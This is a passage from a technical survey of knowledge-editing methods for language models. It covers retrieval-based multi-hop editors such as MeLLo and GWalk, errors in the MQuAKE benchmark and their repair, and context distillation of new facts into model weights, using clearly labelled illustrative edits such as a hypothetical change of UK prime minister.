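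Those are old models with small windows. The missing facts for all 500 of the four-hop questions total at most about 25,000 tokens, which many current models can read at once, though they may still have trouble picking out the right ones. When Feng and colleagues put the facts from all 500 questions into every prompt, the strict score of Qwen-3 1.7B fell from 83.6% to 22.2% and that of Qwen-3 8B from 77.7% to 51.5%. GPT-4.1-mini stayed at 70.8%. So for a capable model and one or two thousand facts, a plain list in the prompt may be good enough. But a million facts of the same length would take about 12 million tokens, and the model would have to process the whole list again for every question unless the system can reuse earlier processing.

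The alternative is to fetch only the edits that look relevant. A retriever, which is a small neural network, turns each stored edit and the question into vectors (embeddings), giving similar vectors to texts on similar subjects. It then returns the edits nearest to the question. Pohl and colleagues fetched the four nearest edits for each question. With 16 edits in the store, GPT-J answered 21.3% of MQuAKE questions correctly this way, compared with 19.8% with all the edits in the prompt, 15.3% after MEMIT and 5.0% without any edit. These scores are low partly because the model had to answer without writing out steps.

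A more basic limit of retrieving once per question is that the question may not name the subject of the edit it needs. "In what year was the head of government of the country where Big Ben stands born?" needs an edit about the United Kingdom, which it doesn't mention. If the store also has edits about the heads of government of forty other countries, they will match the question about as closely as the right one does. The system has to work out the country before it can search for the right edit.

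### MeLLo step by step

MeLLo therefore alternates between answering and searching. Before any question arrives, it writes each edit as a sentence, such as "The head of government of the United Kingdom is Andy Burnham", and stores the sentence with its embedding. The language model's prompt contains a few worked examples that show the format to follow. MeLLo then handles each question as follows.

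1. The model writes the first subquestion, a question about a single fact.
2. It writes a tentative answer from its own stored knowledge, as if there were no edits.
3. The system embeds the subquestion, finds the stored edit with the most similar embedding and inserts that sentence into the text.
4. The model states whether the retrieved sentence contradicts the tentative answer. If it does, the model takes its answer from the sentence. If it does not, the tentative answer stands.
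5. The model writes the next subquestion, using the answer it has just settled on, and the cycle repeats until it can give a final answer.

The Big Ben question takes three rounds. Suppose the store also contains an invented edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome.

| Subquestion | Tentative answer | Nearest stored edit | Contradiction? | Answer used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In which country does Big Ben stand? | United Kingdom | The Eiffel Tower is in Rome | No | United Kingdom |
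| Who is the head of government of the United Kingdom? | Keir Starmer | The head of government of the United Kingdom is Andy Burnham | Yes | Andy Burnham |
| In what year was Andy Burnham born? | 1970 | The head of government of the United Kingdom is Andy Burnham | No | 1970 |

Only the second hop has an edit. The retriever still returns a sentence for the other two, because some stored sentence is always the nearest. In the first round, only the model's own judgement in step 4 stops the system from answering "Rome". On the third hop, the nearest sentence is about the right person but doesn't contain a year of birth, so the model has to treat it as irrelevant and keep 1970.

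As with chain of thought, the bridge is in the text by the time the model needs it, so the model doesn't have to make both hops silently. But the model may split the question badly, the retriever may return the edit for another country, or the model may misjudge a contradiction or not know the unedited facts.

The contradiction check also compares one stored sentence with one answer, so it can miss a consequence that needs some inference. For example, if the question is what office Burnham holds, a model trained on older text may say Mayor of Greater Manchester, his earlier post. The stored sentence about the head of government doesn't strictly contradict that answer, so the model will replace it only if it infers that one person is unlikely to hold both offices at once.

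### MeLLo's results and the effect of each extra hop

Zhong and colleagues varied how many MQuAKE instances had their edits in the store at once. On counterfactual edits, GPT-J answered 38.9% of the multi-hop questions correctly when the store held the edits of one instance, and 14.2% when it held those of 3,000. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 52.1% to 30.9%. On real changes, GPT-3.5's accuracy was much higher and fell much less, from 91.1% to 85.5%.

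These scores were impressive in 2023. Even 14.2% is twice the 7.0% that GPT-J scored after MEMIT applied the edits for a single instance. MEMIT's score comes from answers without written-out reasoning, however, so the reasoning steps explain part of the gap. All of these scores also benefit from MQuAKE's rule, which counts an instance as correct if the model answers any one of three phrasings correctly.

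Accuracy falls with more edits mostly because retrieval gets worse. In the paper's appendix, retrieval accuracy drops from 88.1% to 59.7% as the store grows. If GPT-3.5's score had fallen in the same proportion, it would have gone from 52.1% to about 35%, which accounts for 17 of the 21 points it lost. This is a rough estimate, since it assumes that a question always fails when retrieval does. Retrieval was also not the only problem, because with one edited instance the retriever was right 88% of the time and GPT-3.5 still got almost half the questions wrong.

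Compounding errors explain much of that remainder. Every round has to succeed for the final answer to be right, so if the rounds are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the system answers an n-hop question correctly with probability pⁿ. At 80% per hop, that is 64% for two hops, 51% for three and 41% for four. To answer 80% of four-hop questions correctly, the system would need to get almost 95% of the individual hops right.

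The same formula puts the original scores in a different light. Suppose the test questions divide evenly between two, three and four hops. A system that succeeds on 80% of hops would then score about 52%, which is what GPT-3.5 scored with one instance's edits in the store, and its 30.9% with 3,000 corresponds to about 66% per hop. A loss of 14 points on each step thus becomes a loss of 21 points on the whole question. (The true rates per hop are probably lower, given the three phrasings.)

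Independence is only an approximation. Occasionally a wrong step does no harm, because the old and new entities share the answer. More often, one error causes others. If MeLLo keeps Starmer in the second round, its next subquestion is about Starmer, and good retrieval in the third round won't correct that to Burnham. Feng and colleagues measured this effect for facts supplied in the prompt by checking whether the written reasoning used each required fact correctly. Across their question sets, which also include programming and mathematics problems, 7.9% to 14.6% of all facts were the first in their chain to go wrong, and another 7.6% to 32.2% were lost after an earlier error.

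### What the method costs and what it spares

A model with edited weights can answer the Big Ben question in one go. MeLLo stops three times to search the store, so the model generates text in four stretches, each time with the worked examples and everything written so far in its context. Someone also has to write those examples by hand, and the model has to be capable enough to follow them, which means breaking up the question properly, sticking to the format and judging contradictions. It must also know the unedited facts. MeLLo does much worse with some base models, including Llama-2-7B, than with others.

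General capability does not guarantee success with MeLLo, however. Qwen-3 8B is far stronger than GPT-J, yet with MeLLo it scored only 27.8% on the four-hop questions, one point above its score without any new facts. With the same facts in a plain prompt, it scored 91.6%. Some of the gap is due to the length of the chains, since even 80% accuracy per hop would give only 41% over four hops. The rest suggests that a procedure and prompt designed for the models of 2023 can hinder newer ones, which write out and check their steps without such guidance.

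MeLLo also didn't overtake the plain prompt when the number of facts grew. With the facts from all 500 questions available, Qwen-3 8B reached 24.7% on the strict score with MeLLo and 51.5% with everything in the prompt. Oddly, MeLLo's score had risen from 10.6% as the pool grew, although a larger store should make retrieval harder. Feng and colleagues take the rise as a sign that explicit retrieval handles distracting facts better. That could explain a steady score, but not one that more than doubled. On this evidence, the case for retrieval is strongest when the edits won't fit in the prompt or would take too much compute to read each time.

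In return, the weights don't change. An operator can withdraw an edit by deleting its sentence, without having to undo a change mixed up with thousands of others in the same matrices. When the next prime minister takes office, the operator replaces the old sentence with a new one. The approach also works with models that outsiders can use but not modify, which is how Cohen and colleagues could include GPT-3. The store needs some upkeep, because if it contains sentences for both Starmer and Burnham, the retriever may return either.

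One objection to these methods is that the model itself has learned nothing. Without the store, it still names Starmer and understands what follows from the change no better than before. The usual reply is that people use the whole system, store included, and judge it by its answers. *Knowledge Updating?* (2025) also argues that any change to the weights will inevitably affect other knowledge in the model, including earlier edits, so it is safer to leave the weights alone and let the model reason from retrieved text.

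The reply is good as long as people ask questions that the system can break into lookups. It is weaker when the new fact matters but nobody has asked about it. For example, a model drafting a long article on British politics may mention the prime minister in passing without writing a subquestion, and MeLLo searches its store only when the model has written one. The objection is also stronger for someone who wants to share the model by itself, for instance by publishing its weights.

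Text in the prompt also has side effects, which qualifies the argument about damage. Pohl and colleagues tested edited models on unrelated tasks, including predicting the last word of a passage and choosing the most plausible ending for a text. MEMIT did the least harm to GPT-J and GPT-2 XL. Both prompt-based editors did more harm, and the one that prepended every edit did particularly badly when there were many edits. On RippleEdits, where many of the right answers should stay the same, GPT-J scored 54.3% unedited and 47.8% with 16 edits in its prompt.

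Their retriever always inserted four edits, whether or not they were relevant to the task. It became less disruptive on most of these measures as the store grew past 16 edits, probably because it could then find edits closer to the subject. A system that inserted nothing when no edit applied would answer unrelated questions exactly as the unedited model does. MeLLo uses the language model itself to determine whether an edit applies, but only after the edit is already in the text, whereas memory editors such as SERAC and PokeMQA use a separately trained component.

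## Later memory editors and the corrected benchmark

MeLLo uses a single prompt to make one language model split the question, answer each part and compare the answer with a retrieved edit. Later memory editors also leave the model's weights unchanged, but each moves or changes at least one of these steps. Nearly all have large reported gains over MeLLo on MQuAKE, but the gains are hard to compare because many of the benchmark's expected answers are wrong and some editors look up facts that MeLLo has to recall.

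### A trained detector in place of the contradiction check

*PokeMQA* (Gu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) took the contradiction check out of the prompt. It stores edits as sentences, as MeLLo does, and handles each hop as follows.

1. The language model writes the next subquestion, such as "Who is the head of government of the United Kingdom?"
2. A small classifier embeds the subquestion and the stored edits separately and discards the edits that are clearly irrelevant.
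3. A second classifier reads the subquestion together with each remaining edit and estimates the probability that the edit answers it.
4. If an edit passes, the system puts the likeliest one in the prompt and the model takes its answer from there. If none passes, the model answers from its own knowledge.

Unlike in MeLLo, an edit that fails the test never enters the text. To train the classifiers, Gu and colleagues took other edits from MQuAKE and had Vicuna-13B write three questions for each. They excluded every edit that had the same subject and relation as a fact in the test set.

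Gu and colleagues also noticed that systems sometimes reach the right answer through wrong steps. Their hop-wise accuracy therefore counts a question as solved only if every intermediate answer matches the expected chain. The table compares it with ordinary multi-hop accuracy, both in percent, on the 3,000 counterfactual instances.

| Model | Editor | Multi-hop, one instance's edits stored | Hop-wise, one instance's edits stored | Multi-hop, all edits stored | Hop-wise, all edits stored |
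|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | MeLLo | 33.6 | 9.9 | 17.3 | 9.9 |
| Llama-2 7B | PokeMQA | 44.1 | 30.6 | 32.8 | 23.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | MeLLo | 57.4 | 28.8 | 35.3 | 25.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | PokeMQA | 67.3 | 56.4 | 45.9 | 39.8 |

The stricter measure lowers PokeMQA's scores by 6 to 14 points and MeLLo's by 7 to 29. The largest gap is on MQuAKE-T, whose edits are real changes. With one instance's edits in the store, MeLLo on Llama-2 scored 97.7% on multi-hop accuracy but 0.2% on hop-wise accuracy. Gu and colleagues attribute this to shortcuts. Many of these questions ask who heads the government of some country, and the only sentence in the store names that person, so a model can copy the name without working out the country.

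Hop-wise accuracy depends on a program finding the intermediate answers in the model's text, so a model that skips an obvious step or writes it in an unexpected format fails even if its reasoning is sound. For the same editor, model and setting, Lu, Zhou and colleagues list 65.8% and 55.3% in *Knowledge Editing with Dynamic Knowledge Graphs for Multi-Hop Question Answering*, taking both figures from another study. The 0.2% therefore probably reflects the prompt or the parsing as well as the shortcuts.

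### A search over reasoning steps

MeLLo settles each answer before moving on and never revisits it. *DeepEdit* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) replaces this with a search in which both the edits and the model's own statements are candidates for steps in the chain of reasoning.

1. The language model writes one reasoning step from its own knowledge, such as "The head of government of the United Kingdom is Keir Starmer".
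2. The system retrieves the stored edits closest to that step. These edits and the model's own step are the candidates.
3. The same language model, using a separate short prompt for each test, checks every candidate against four constraints. A step must not repeat an earlier one, must connect with the step before it, must not conflict with an edit and must be relevant to the question.
4. Among the candidates that pass, the system prefers edits to the model's own step, and closer edits to more distant ones.
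5. It continues from the chosen step and stops at the first answer. If it reaches a dead end, it can return to an earlier step and try another candidate.

In the example, the sentence about Starmer conflicts with a stored edit and fails, while the edit about Burnham passes all four tests.

With all edits in the store, DeepEdit reached 38.0% accuracy with GPT-3.5, compared with 20.0% for MeLLo, but only 11.2% with Llama-2 7B, compared with 10.8% for MeLLo. Wang and colleagues scored one phrasing per instance, so these figures are lower than they would be under MQuAKE's usual rule. DeepEdit's search depends on how well the model checks its own steps. GPT-3.5 applied the constraints correctly more than 90% of the time and Llama-2 about 80%, and a chain requires many such checks.

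DeepEdit only slightly reduced accuracy on neighbouring facts. On CounterFact, a benchmark of deliberately false edits, Llama-2 scored 85.3% on these facts without an editor, 84.1% with DeepEdit, 82.7% with MeLLo and 80.9% after MEMIT.

DeepEdit's largest gain came on MQuAKE-Hard, a set of 429 four-hop questions that Wang and colleagues assembled, in which all four facts have been edited. GPT-3.5 scored 48.0% with DeepEdit and 1.6% with MeLLo. The set suits DeepEdit particularly well because DeepEdit prefers edits to the model's own knowledge, which is always right when every hop has an edit, whereas most hops in ordinary use have none.

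### Edits as links in a graph

A retriever that compares whole sentences easily confuses edits about different countries. A knowledge graph avoids this by storing facts as labelled links between entities, so a program can find the United Kingdom and then follow its "head of government" link. *LLM-Based Multi-Hop Question Answering with Knowledge Graph Integration in Evolving Environments* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced GMeLLo, an editor based on this idea.

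1. A language model turns each edit sentence into a triple, choosing the relation from a list of 50. The system deletes the old link from a graph based on Wikidata and adds the new one.
2. The language model turns the question into a starting entity and a chain of relations, such as Big Ben → country → head of government → year of birth.
3. A program converts the chain into a database query, and the graph returns whatever lies at the end.
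4. Separately, the language model answers the question with the most similar edits in its prompt.
5. The system uses the graph's answer if there is one, and the model's answer otherwise.

Edits propagate automatically in such a system, because a new link changes the result of every query that passes through it. The number of edits also hardly affects the graph query's accuracy. In Chen and colleagues' tests with GPT-J, the graph query alone answered 43.3% of the counterfactual questions however many edits were stored. The prompted model alone fell from 71.0% with edits from one instance to 12.2% with edits from 3,000, and the two combined fell from 76.3% to 49.0%.

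But the graph also supplies the unedited facts. Burnham's birth year comes from Wikidata, so the language model doesn't need to know it. MQuAKE's facts also come from Wikidata, and Chen and colleagues chose the 50 relations by how often they occur in the test questions, two advantages that MeLLo lacks.

StruEdit (Bi, Liu and colleagues, *STRUEDIT*, 2024) relies entirely on the store. The language model writes out its reasoning, and the system keeps only the first entity and the relations. It follows those relations through a graph, asking the model to choose the closest label where the wording differs (for instance, "spouse of" and "married to"). Bi and colleagues built the graph from MQuAKE's triples, so it contains both the edits and the unedited facts in each chain.

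This explains some nearly perfect scores. When the model received the facts in structured form, it answered 100% of the questions with one instance's facts available, and GPT-3.5 still answered 97.4% with every instance's facts available. When GPT-3.5 had to work out the relations from an ordinary question, it scored 85.3% on the same instances. These experiments test whether a model can translate a question into relations and match them to database labels, not whether it can combine a new fact with what it already knows.

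That may be a good trade for someone who only wants right answers. With Llama-2 7B, StruEdit took about 2 seconds per question, compared with 13 to 22 for MeLLo. But somebody has to maintain a graph of everything users might ask about, including facts that nobody has edited.

Two other editors store only the edits and rely on the model for all other facts. KEDKG, by Lu and colleagues, uses a fine-tuned model to split the question in one step, with placeholders for entities not yet known. Small classifiers then look for a matching entity and relation in the graph of edits. A new edit replaces any older one with the same subject and relation, so the graph cannot contain two current prime ministers for the same country. KEDKG can also extract a reverse link from an edit. For example, if an edit changes the author of *Misery* to Richard Dawkins, KEDKG can also record *Misery* as a notable work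 by Dawkins. On Llama-2 with all edits stored, it scored 48.3% on multi-hop accuracy and 43.9% on hop-wise accuracy, well above PokeMQA.

*Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis*, by Simon and Ewetz, presents CHECK, which corrects mistakes in splitting a question into a chain of relations. CHECK labels the input and output of each relation as a person, place or thing, much as a compiler checks the types in a program. Finding who governs the country where Big Ben stands takes "country" (thing to place) and then "head of government" (place to person). If the model lists them in the wrong order, the first relation produces a person, but the second takes a thing. CHECK then looks for an order in which the types fit, and if there is none, it asks the model for a new chain with more random sampling. The types are too broad to catch every error. For example, CHECK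 cannot detect that "mother" and "spouse" have been swapped, because both lead from a person to a person.

The table shows what each editor changes and where it gets the facts that nobody has edited.

| Editor | Main change from MeLLo | Source of unedited facts |
|---|---|---|
| PokeMQA | Trained classifiers decide whether an edit applies | Language model |
| DeepEdit | Search over steps, with four constraints | Language model |
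| GMeLLo | Database query, with the prompted model as a fallback | Wikidata, then the language model |
| StruEdit | Every answer read from a graph | Graph built from the benchmark |
| KEDKG | Question split in one go, edits in a graph | Language model |
| CHECK | Type checks on the chain of relations | Language model |

### What is wrong with MQuAKE

Each MQuAKE instance has its own edits and an expected answer that takes only those edits into account, but most tests of memory editors put the edits of many instances into one store. One instance asks who created the official language of the city where the games studio Housemarque is headquartered. The city is Helsinki and the language is Finnish. The instance's edit makes William Shakespeare the creator of Finnish, so the expected answer is Shakespeare. But an edit from another instance changes Helsinki's official language to Black Speech,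 which J. R. R. Tolkien created. With both edits in the store, the correct answer is Tolkien, and the benchmark marks it wrong.

Wang and colleagues found that edits from other instances broke 998 of the 3,000 expected answers in this way. A perfect editor would score only about 67% with all the edits in the store. GMeLLo's best result in that setting, 66.4% with GPT-3.5 Turbo, is at that level. Wang and colleagues dropped the broken instances and called the remainder MQuAKE-2002. GPT-3.5 with DeepEdit scored 53.7% on this set, compared with 38.0% on the original 3,000 instances.

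The fullest audit is by Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *MQUAKE-REMASTERED*. (Its first author is Shaochen Zhong, while Zexuan Zhong led the work on MQuAKE itself.) They found five kinds of error:

- **Edits that break other edited instances**, as in the Helsinki example. These affect 14 instances when the store holds the edits of 100 and 998 when it holds those of all 3,000.
- **Edits that break unedited instances.** Applying the edits of just 100 instances affects 2,013 of the 3,000 counterfactual instances (67%) and 1,421 of the 1,868 instances in MQuAKE-T (76%).
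- **Incomplete questions.** In 672 of the 3,000 instances, all three phrasings leave out part of the chain. One asks for Albert Mohler's religion when the chain is about the religion of his employer.
- **Contradictory edits.** One edit says that Nintendo makes the Ford Mustang and another says that Fiat does. This affects three instances.
- **Duplicates**, of which there are four in the subset of 3,000.

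The 67% and 76% figures matter only for tests that include unedited questions. MQuAKE's original tests, and most later ones, cover only edited instances. This avoids the error, but it also means the tests don't penalize an editor that applies edits too readily.

In September 2024, Zhong and colleagues corrected their subset, removing contradictory edits and conflicts between edited instances. The corrected set still has 633 incomplete questions and 17 duplicates, and when 1,000 instances are edited, their edits still break 53% of the instances. It also has fewer four-hop questions, 729 instead of 1,000. Scores on the old and new versions are therefore not directly comparable, even for the same editor.

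### The repair and the rerun

Zhong, Lu and colleagues corrected the contradictory edits, replaced the duplicates and had Llama-3.1 405B rewrite the questions. They used masking to handle conflicts between instances. Before each question, a program removes from the store any edit that would change a fact the expected answer depends on. Masking removes at most as many edits as the question has hops and keeps every instance usable. It does not work for weight editors, which cannot remove an edit from the weights for one question and restore it for the next. For those methods, they selected 6,334 instances whose edits do not conflict.

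They measured the effect of the repairs with GWalk, a simple editor of their own that stores only the edits, in a graph. The language model splits the question into a subject and a list of relations. At each hop, GWalk searches the graph for the subject and then for the relation, and it uses the edit only if both are similar enough. Otherwise the language model answers. The table gives GWalk's percent accuracy with Llama-3.1 8B over edited and unedited instances together.

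| Errors repaired | 100 instances edited | 1,000 edited | All 3,000 edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5 | 42.7 | 39.6 |
| Conflicts between edited instances | 46.8 | 53.3 | 71.4 |
| Conflicts with unedited instances | 71.2 | 61.7 | 39.9 |
| Incomplete questions | 49.3 | 47.2 | 45.1 |
| All | 76.8 | 75.0 | 71.5 |

GWalk's accuracy on the original benchmark appears to fall as edits accumulate and never reaches 50%. On the repaired benchmark, its accuracy is about 75% and falls by only five points over the same range of edits. The original's errors also shrink the measured differences between editors, because they lower a good editor's score more than a poor one's. With Vicuna-7B and 1,000 instances edited, the repair raised GWalk from 36.1% to 57.4% but left MeLLo at about 14%.

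The next table shows accuracy on the repaired set with all 3,000 instances edited, again in percent.

| Model | MeLLo | DeepEdit | GWalk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 6.8 | under 1 | 66.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 15.9 | under 1 | 51.0 |
| Llama-3 8B | 2.3 | 12.6 | 70.6 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 2.5 | 9.5 | 71.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.1 | 5.4 | 66.7 |

GWalk is far ahead on every model. DeepEdit does better than MeLLo on the Llama models and worse on the rest. Zhong, Lu and colleagues attribute scores under 1% to models not following the format of the prompt's worked examples, so the ranking partly reflects how well a prompt suits a model. Llama-3 is a stronger model than Vicuna but scores lower with MeLLo.

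GWalk does better largely because of how it retrieves edits. For the subquestion "Who is Twitter's CEO?", MeLLo retrieved an edit about the chief executive of CBS because the two sentences are similar. GWalk looked for Twitter first and found the right edit. In another case, no edit concerned the film *Premam*, and GWalk retrieved nothing. MeLLo retrieved a sentence placing the origin of Carnatic music in Poland, and its next subquestion was about the capital of Poland. With Qwen2.5-7B, GWalk's accuracy on unedited questions fell only from 65.4% with one instance edited to 63.4% with 1,000.

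In the rerun, on the conflict-free set with Vicuna-7B and all instances edited, PokeMQA scored 30.8% on the edited instances in the training split and 3.3% on those held out for testing. The held-out questions are harder, but GWalk, which needs no training, dropped only from 62.1% to 44.6%. PokeMQA's classifiers had apparently learned a good deal that was specific to their training edits. There is a similar concern about KEDKG. Lu and colleagues trained it on the 9,218 instances of MQuAKE-CF and tested it on the 3,000-instance set. They report no overlap, but Zhong, Lu and colleagues describe the 3,000 as a subset of the 9,218.

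Simon and Ewetz ran their own comparison on the unrepaired subset and on MQuAKE-2002. With Vicuna-7B on MQuAKE-2002, CHECK scored 63.7%, PokeMQA 40.5%, DeepEdit 20.6% and MeLLo 9.8%. DeepEdit, which had done well on MQuAKE-Hard, scored only 0.9% to 6.5% there with smaller models. They reported accuracy per question as well as under MQuAKE's any-of-three rule. On the unrepaired subset, scores under the rule were typically 1.4 to 2.3 times the per-question scores. CHECK with Vicuna-7B, for example, scored 47.6% under the rule and 30.9% per question.

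Both reruns are limited because the people running each test had designed the winning editor. Zhong, Lu and colleagues also left out GMeLLo and StruEdit because their code was not public in time, so nobody has compared all the graph editors on the repaired benchmark. Results for the same editor can also vary widely between research groups. For MeLLo on Vicuna-7B with all of MQuAKE-T's edits in the store, the original tests gave 51.3%, Gu and colleagues got 19.9%, and Zhong, Lu and colleagues got 30.8%. A ten-point gain over a published MeLLo score is therefore weak evidence that an editor is better. GWalk's lead of more than 35 points on every model in the table is much harder to explain by this variation.

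### Whether decomposition still helps

The real changes in MQuAKE-T are now a weak test. *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B answered 60.8% of the two-hop questions correctly before any editing. The counterfactual edits do not have this problem, and recent work mostly uses the corrected subset, though studies still measure success differently. Huang and colleagues tested 200 instances from the subset and counted a success whenever the edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one, so a model can pass without ever producing the new answer.

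Researchers continue to build on explicit decomposition. *Hybrid-DMKG* (2025) extends it to questions that combine text and images. *HyperPatch* (2026) uses GPT-4o-mini to split the questions and tests both GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-8B as the model that reasons to an answer. Neither model is close to the strongest models of late 2026. None of the editors described here has been compared with a current reasoning model that plans its own searches.

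The available evidence suggests that decomposition adds little when the relevant edit is already in the prompt. Zhong, Lu and colleagues tested GWalk on RippleEdits one edit at a time. For popular facts with the edit in the first hop, GWalk scored 85.7%, compared with 85.1% for a plain prompt and 45.1% for MeLLo. With the edit in the second hop, GWalk scored 81.8%, MeLLo 77.1% and the plain prompt 67.6%. The plain prompt's scores seem to come from Cohen and colleagues' tests of the original LLaMA, while GWalk and MeLLo ran on Llama-2, so the second-hop gain may partly reflect the newer model. In Feng and colleagues' tests, Qwen-3 8B did far better with a plain list of facts than with MeLLo, which also suggests that decomposition adds little.

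The argument for decomposition is stronger when the store of edits is too large for the model to read. A reasoning model may be able to plan the lookups without MeLLo's worked examples, but it would still need a store that returns the right edit, or nothing when no edit applies. All these editors also rely on questions breaking down into facts of the form subject, relation and object. MQuAKE contains only such questions, so it doesn't test how the editors handle consequences that require other kinds of inference.

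## Distilling the effect of a prompt into the weights

A model that relies on a memory editor returns to its old answers once the retrieved text is gone. Context distillation tries to make the effect permanent by training a student model, without the new fact in its prompt, to match the predictions of a teacher model that has the fact in its prompt. The teacher's predictions reflect whatever consequences it can work out from the fact, so a student that matches those predictions should learn the consequences too.

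### From instructions to facts

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) introduced the technique in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* to save the space and computation that a long prompt uses. Their prompt contained fourteen conversations with a polite, helpful assistant, and they wanted a model that would behave as if those conversations were in its prompt. Fine-tuning on the text of the prompt doesn't achieve this. A model with the numbers 1 to 63 in its prompt predicts 64 next, but a model fine-tuned on that list doesn't start at 64, because it has only learned that such lists are more common. Similarly, training on "The UK prime minister is Andy Burnham" makes that sentence more probable, while putting it in the prompt changes what the model predicts in other sentences.

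The loss is KL(p₀(X | C) ‖ p(X)), where C is the prompt, p₀ is the original model, p is the model being trained, and X is ordinary text from a large corpus.

Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, extended the method to task instructions, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning. They tested an 11-billion-parameter model on ten language tasks, using a 100-point measure of overlap with a reference answer. The model scored 9.0 without instructions, 43.4 with the instructions in its prompt and 34.7 after distillation. Distillation kept 75% of the gain from the instructions, and the distilled model processed about one eleventh as many tokens as the prompted one.

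Snell and colleagues also tested whether distillation can replace something it taught earlier. They trained a model to associate four tasks with four index numbers, shuffled the numbers and distilled again. When each number appeared only with inputs typical of its task, the model mostly recognised the task from the input, and it still performed that task 61% of the time when given the wrong number. Mixing the inputs reduced this to 16%, and accuracy with the right number was 70%. A student can evidently learn an unintended cue if the training text allows it.

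General text is a poor choice of X for a fact edit. Very little of it mentions Burnham, so the teacher and student would agree almost everywhere and the student would learn almost nothing. In *Propagating Knowledge Updates to LMs Through Distillation*, Padmanabhan, Onoe and colleagues (2023) solved this by generating text about the entity.

### The algorithm and a small example

The method starts from a one-sentence definition d of an entity, such as "Andy Burnham is the prime minister of the United Kingdom".

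1. A generator model writes five continuations of the definition, each up to 40 tokens long. The generator is either GPT-3.5 or the model that is to be edited. If a continuation doesn't mention the entity, the program puts the name in front of it. Together, the continuations form the transfer set.
2. The teacher, a frozen copy of the model, reads the definition followed by a continuation and gives a probability distribution for every token of the continuation.
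3. The student reads the continuation alone and does the same.
4. The program computes the KL divergence between the two distributions at each token after the entity's name, averages these values and updates the student's weights to reduce the average.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 several times for each continuation (five times for the smaller models).

For a continuation c of n tokens in which the name ends at token ℓ, the loss is

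L = 1/(n − ℓ) × Σ KL( p(· | d, c₁…cⱼ₋₁) ‖ q(· | c₁…cⱼ₋₁) ), summed over j = ℓ + 1, …, n,

where p is the teacher and q the student. The loss leaves out the tokens up to the end of the name because the student cannot yet tell whom the sentence is about. Matching the teacher there would teach it to expect Burnham in any sentence.

Suppose that one continuation is "Andy Burnham works in Downing Street". After "works in", the teacher gives "Downing" a probability of 0.60, "Manchester" 0.10 and everything else 0.30. The student still associates Burnham with his earlier post as Mayor of Greater Manchester, so it gives them 0.05, 0.60 and 0.35. The divergence is

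0.60 ln(0.60/0.05) + 0.10 ln(0.10/0.60) + 0.30 ln(0.30/0.35) ≈ 1.27.

The table adds invented probabilities for the other three tokens and treats all of each token's alternatives as one group. The last two columns show how strongly each kind of training raises the token's logit. For distillation, this is the teacher's probability minus the student's. For fine-tuning on the continuation, it is 1 minus the student's probability.

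| Next token | Teacher | Student | KL | Push from distillation | Push from fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| works | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| in | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Downing | 0.60 | 0.05 | 1.27 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| Street | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

"Downing" accounts for more than 99% of the distillation loss. Knowing that Burnham is prime minister hardly helps to predict the other tokens, so they cause almost no change. Fine-tuning pushes hardest on "works", an arbitrary word choice unrelated to the new fact.

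### Results on new entities

Padmanabhan and colleagues used two benchmarks from earlier work by some of the same researchers. Entity Inferences has 170 multiple-choice questions about 85 entities, written so that the entity's definition makes the answer easy to guess. For example, the definition says that *Dracula* is a drama horror television series, and the model has to complete "Dracula makes me ___" with "scared". Entity Cloze By Date (ECBD) has 1,000 Wikipedia sentences about 153 entities that first appeared in 2022, and measures the model's perplexity on a phrase missing from each sentence. The definition is the first sentence of the entity's Wikipedia page.

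The table shows the results for GPT-Neo, which has 1.3 billion parameters. Locality on Entity Inferences is accuracy on similar questions about the other entities.

| Method | Entity Inferences, accuracy (%) | Change in locality (points) | ECBD, perplexity | ECBD, share of the prompt gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 34.1 | – | 31.0 | – |
| MEND | 41.8 | +0.3 | 35.2 | below 0 |
| Fine-tuning on the definition | 57.7 | −15.9 | 28.5 | 27% |
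| Fine-tuning on the definition and continuations | 66.5 | −5.3 | 28.9 | 23% |
| Distillation, GPT-Neo's continuations | 61.8 | −1.6 | 26.0 | 55% |
| Distillation, GPT-3.5's continuations | 65.9 | −1.6 | 25.3 | 63% |
| Definition in the prompt | 60.0 | 0 | 21.9 | 100% |

On Entity Inferences, the model distilled with GPT-3.5's continuations was more accurate than the prompted model it was trained to imitate. Padmanabhan and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 may have added information missing from the definition. Chance may also have contributed, since the 5.9-point gap is only ten questions. Fine-tuning the model on the same continuations made it just as accurate but harmed its answers about other entities more.

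The methods differ more on ECBD. Distillation with GPT-3.5's continuations achieved about 63% of the perplexity reduction that came from putting the definition in the prompt, more than twice what either kind of fine-tuning achieved. The figure is 58% when calculated with the logarithm of perplexity. Distillation lowered LLaMA-2-7B's perplexity from 8.6 to 7.8, while putting the definition in the prompt lowered it to 7.2. Distillation therefore achieved about 57% of the prompt's reduction, although rounding could move this by about seven points either way. Fine-tuning the same model on the definition raised perplexity to 9.0.

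These gains are modest in absolute terms. A perplexity of 25 corresponds to a probability of about 4% per token, so the edited model would rarely produce the missing phrase by itself. GPT-Neo's perplexity also fell by 0.5 on sentences about unrelated entities, compared with 5.7 on the target sentences, so a small part of the gain may come from adapting to Wikipedia's style.

The GPT-Neo experiments took less than four GPU hours each, and the LLaMA-2-7B experiments took up to 30. If a LLaMA-2-7B run covered all 153 entities, each entity took up to 12 GPU minutes on average, far longer than it takes to add a sentence to a store.

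### Where the information comes from

GPT-3.5's continuations repeat much of the definition, so the student might be learning only from them. Padmanabhan and colleagues tested this by giving GPT-Neo a definition or continuations from a different entity.

| Definition in the teacher's prompt | Continuations | ECBD perplexity | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another entity's | Right | 33.6 | +2.6 |
| Right | Other entities' | 28.9 | −2.1 |
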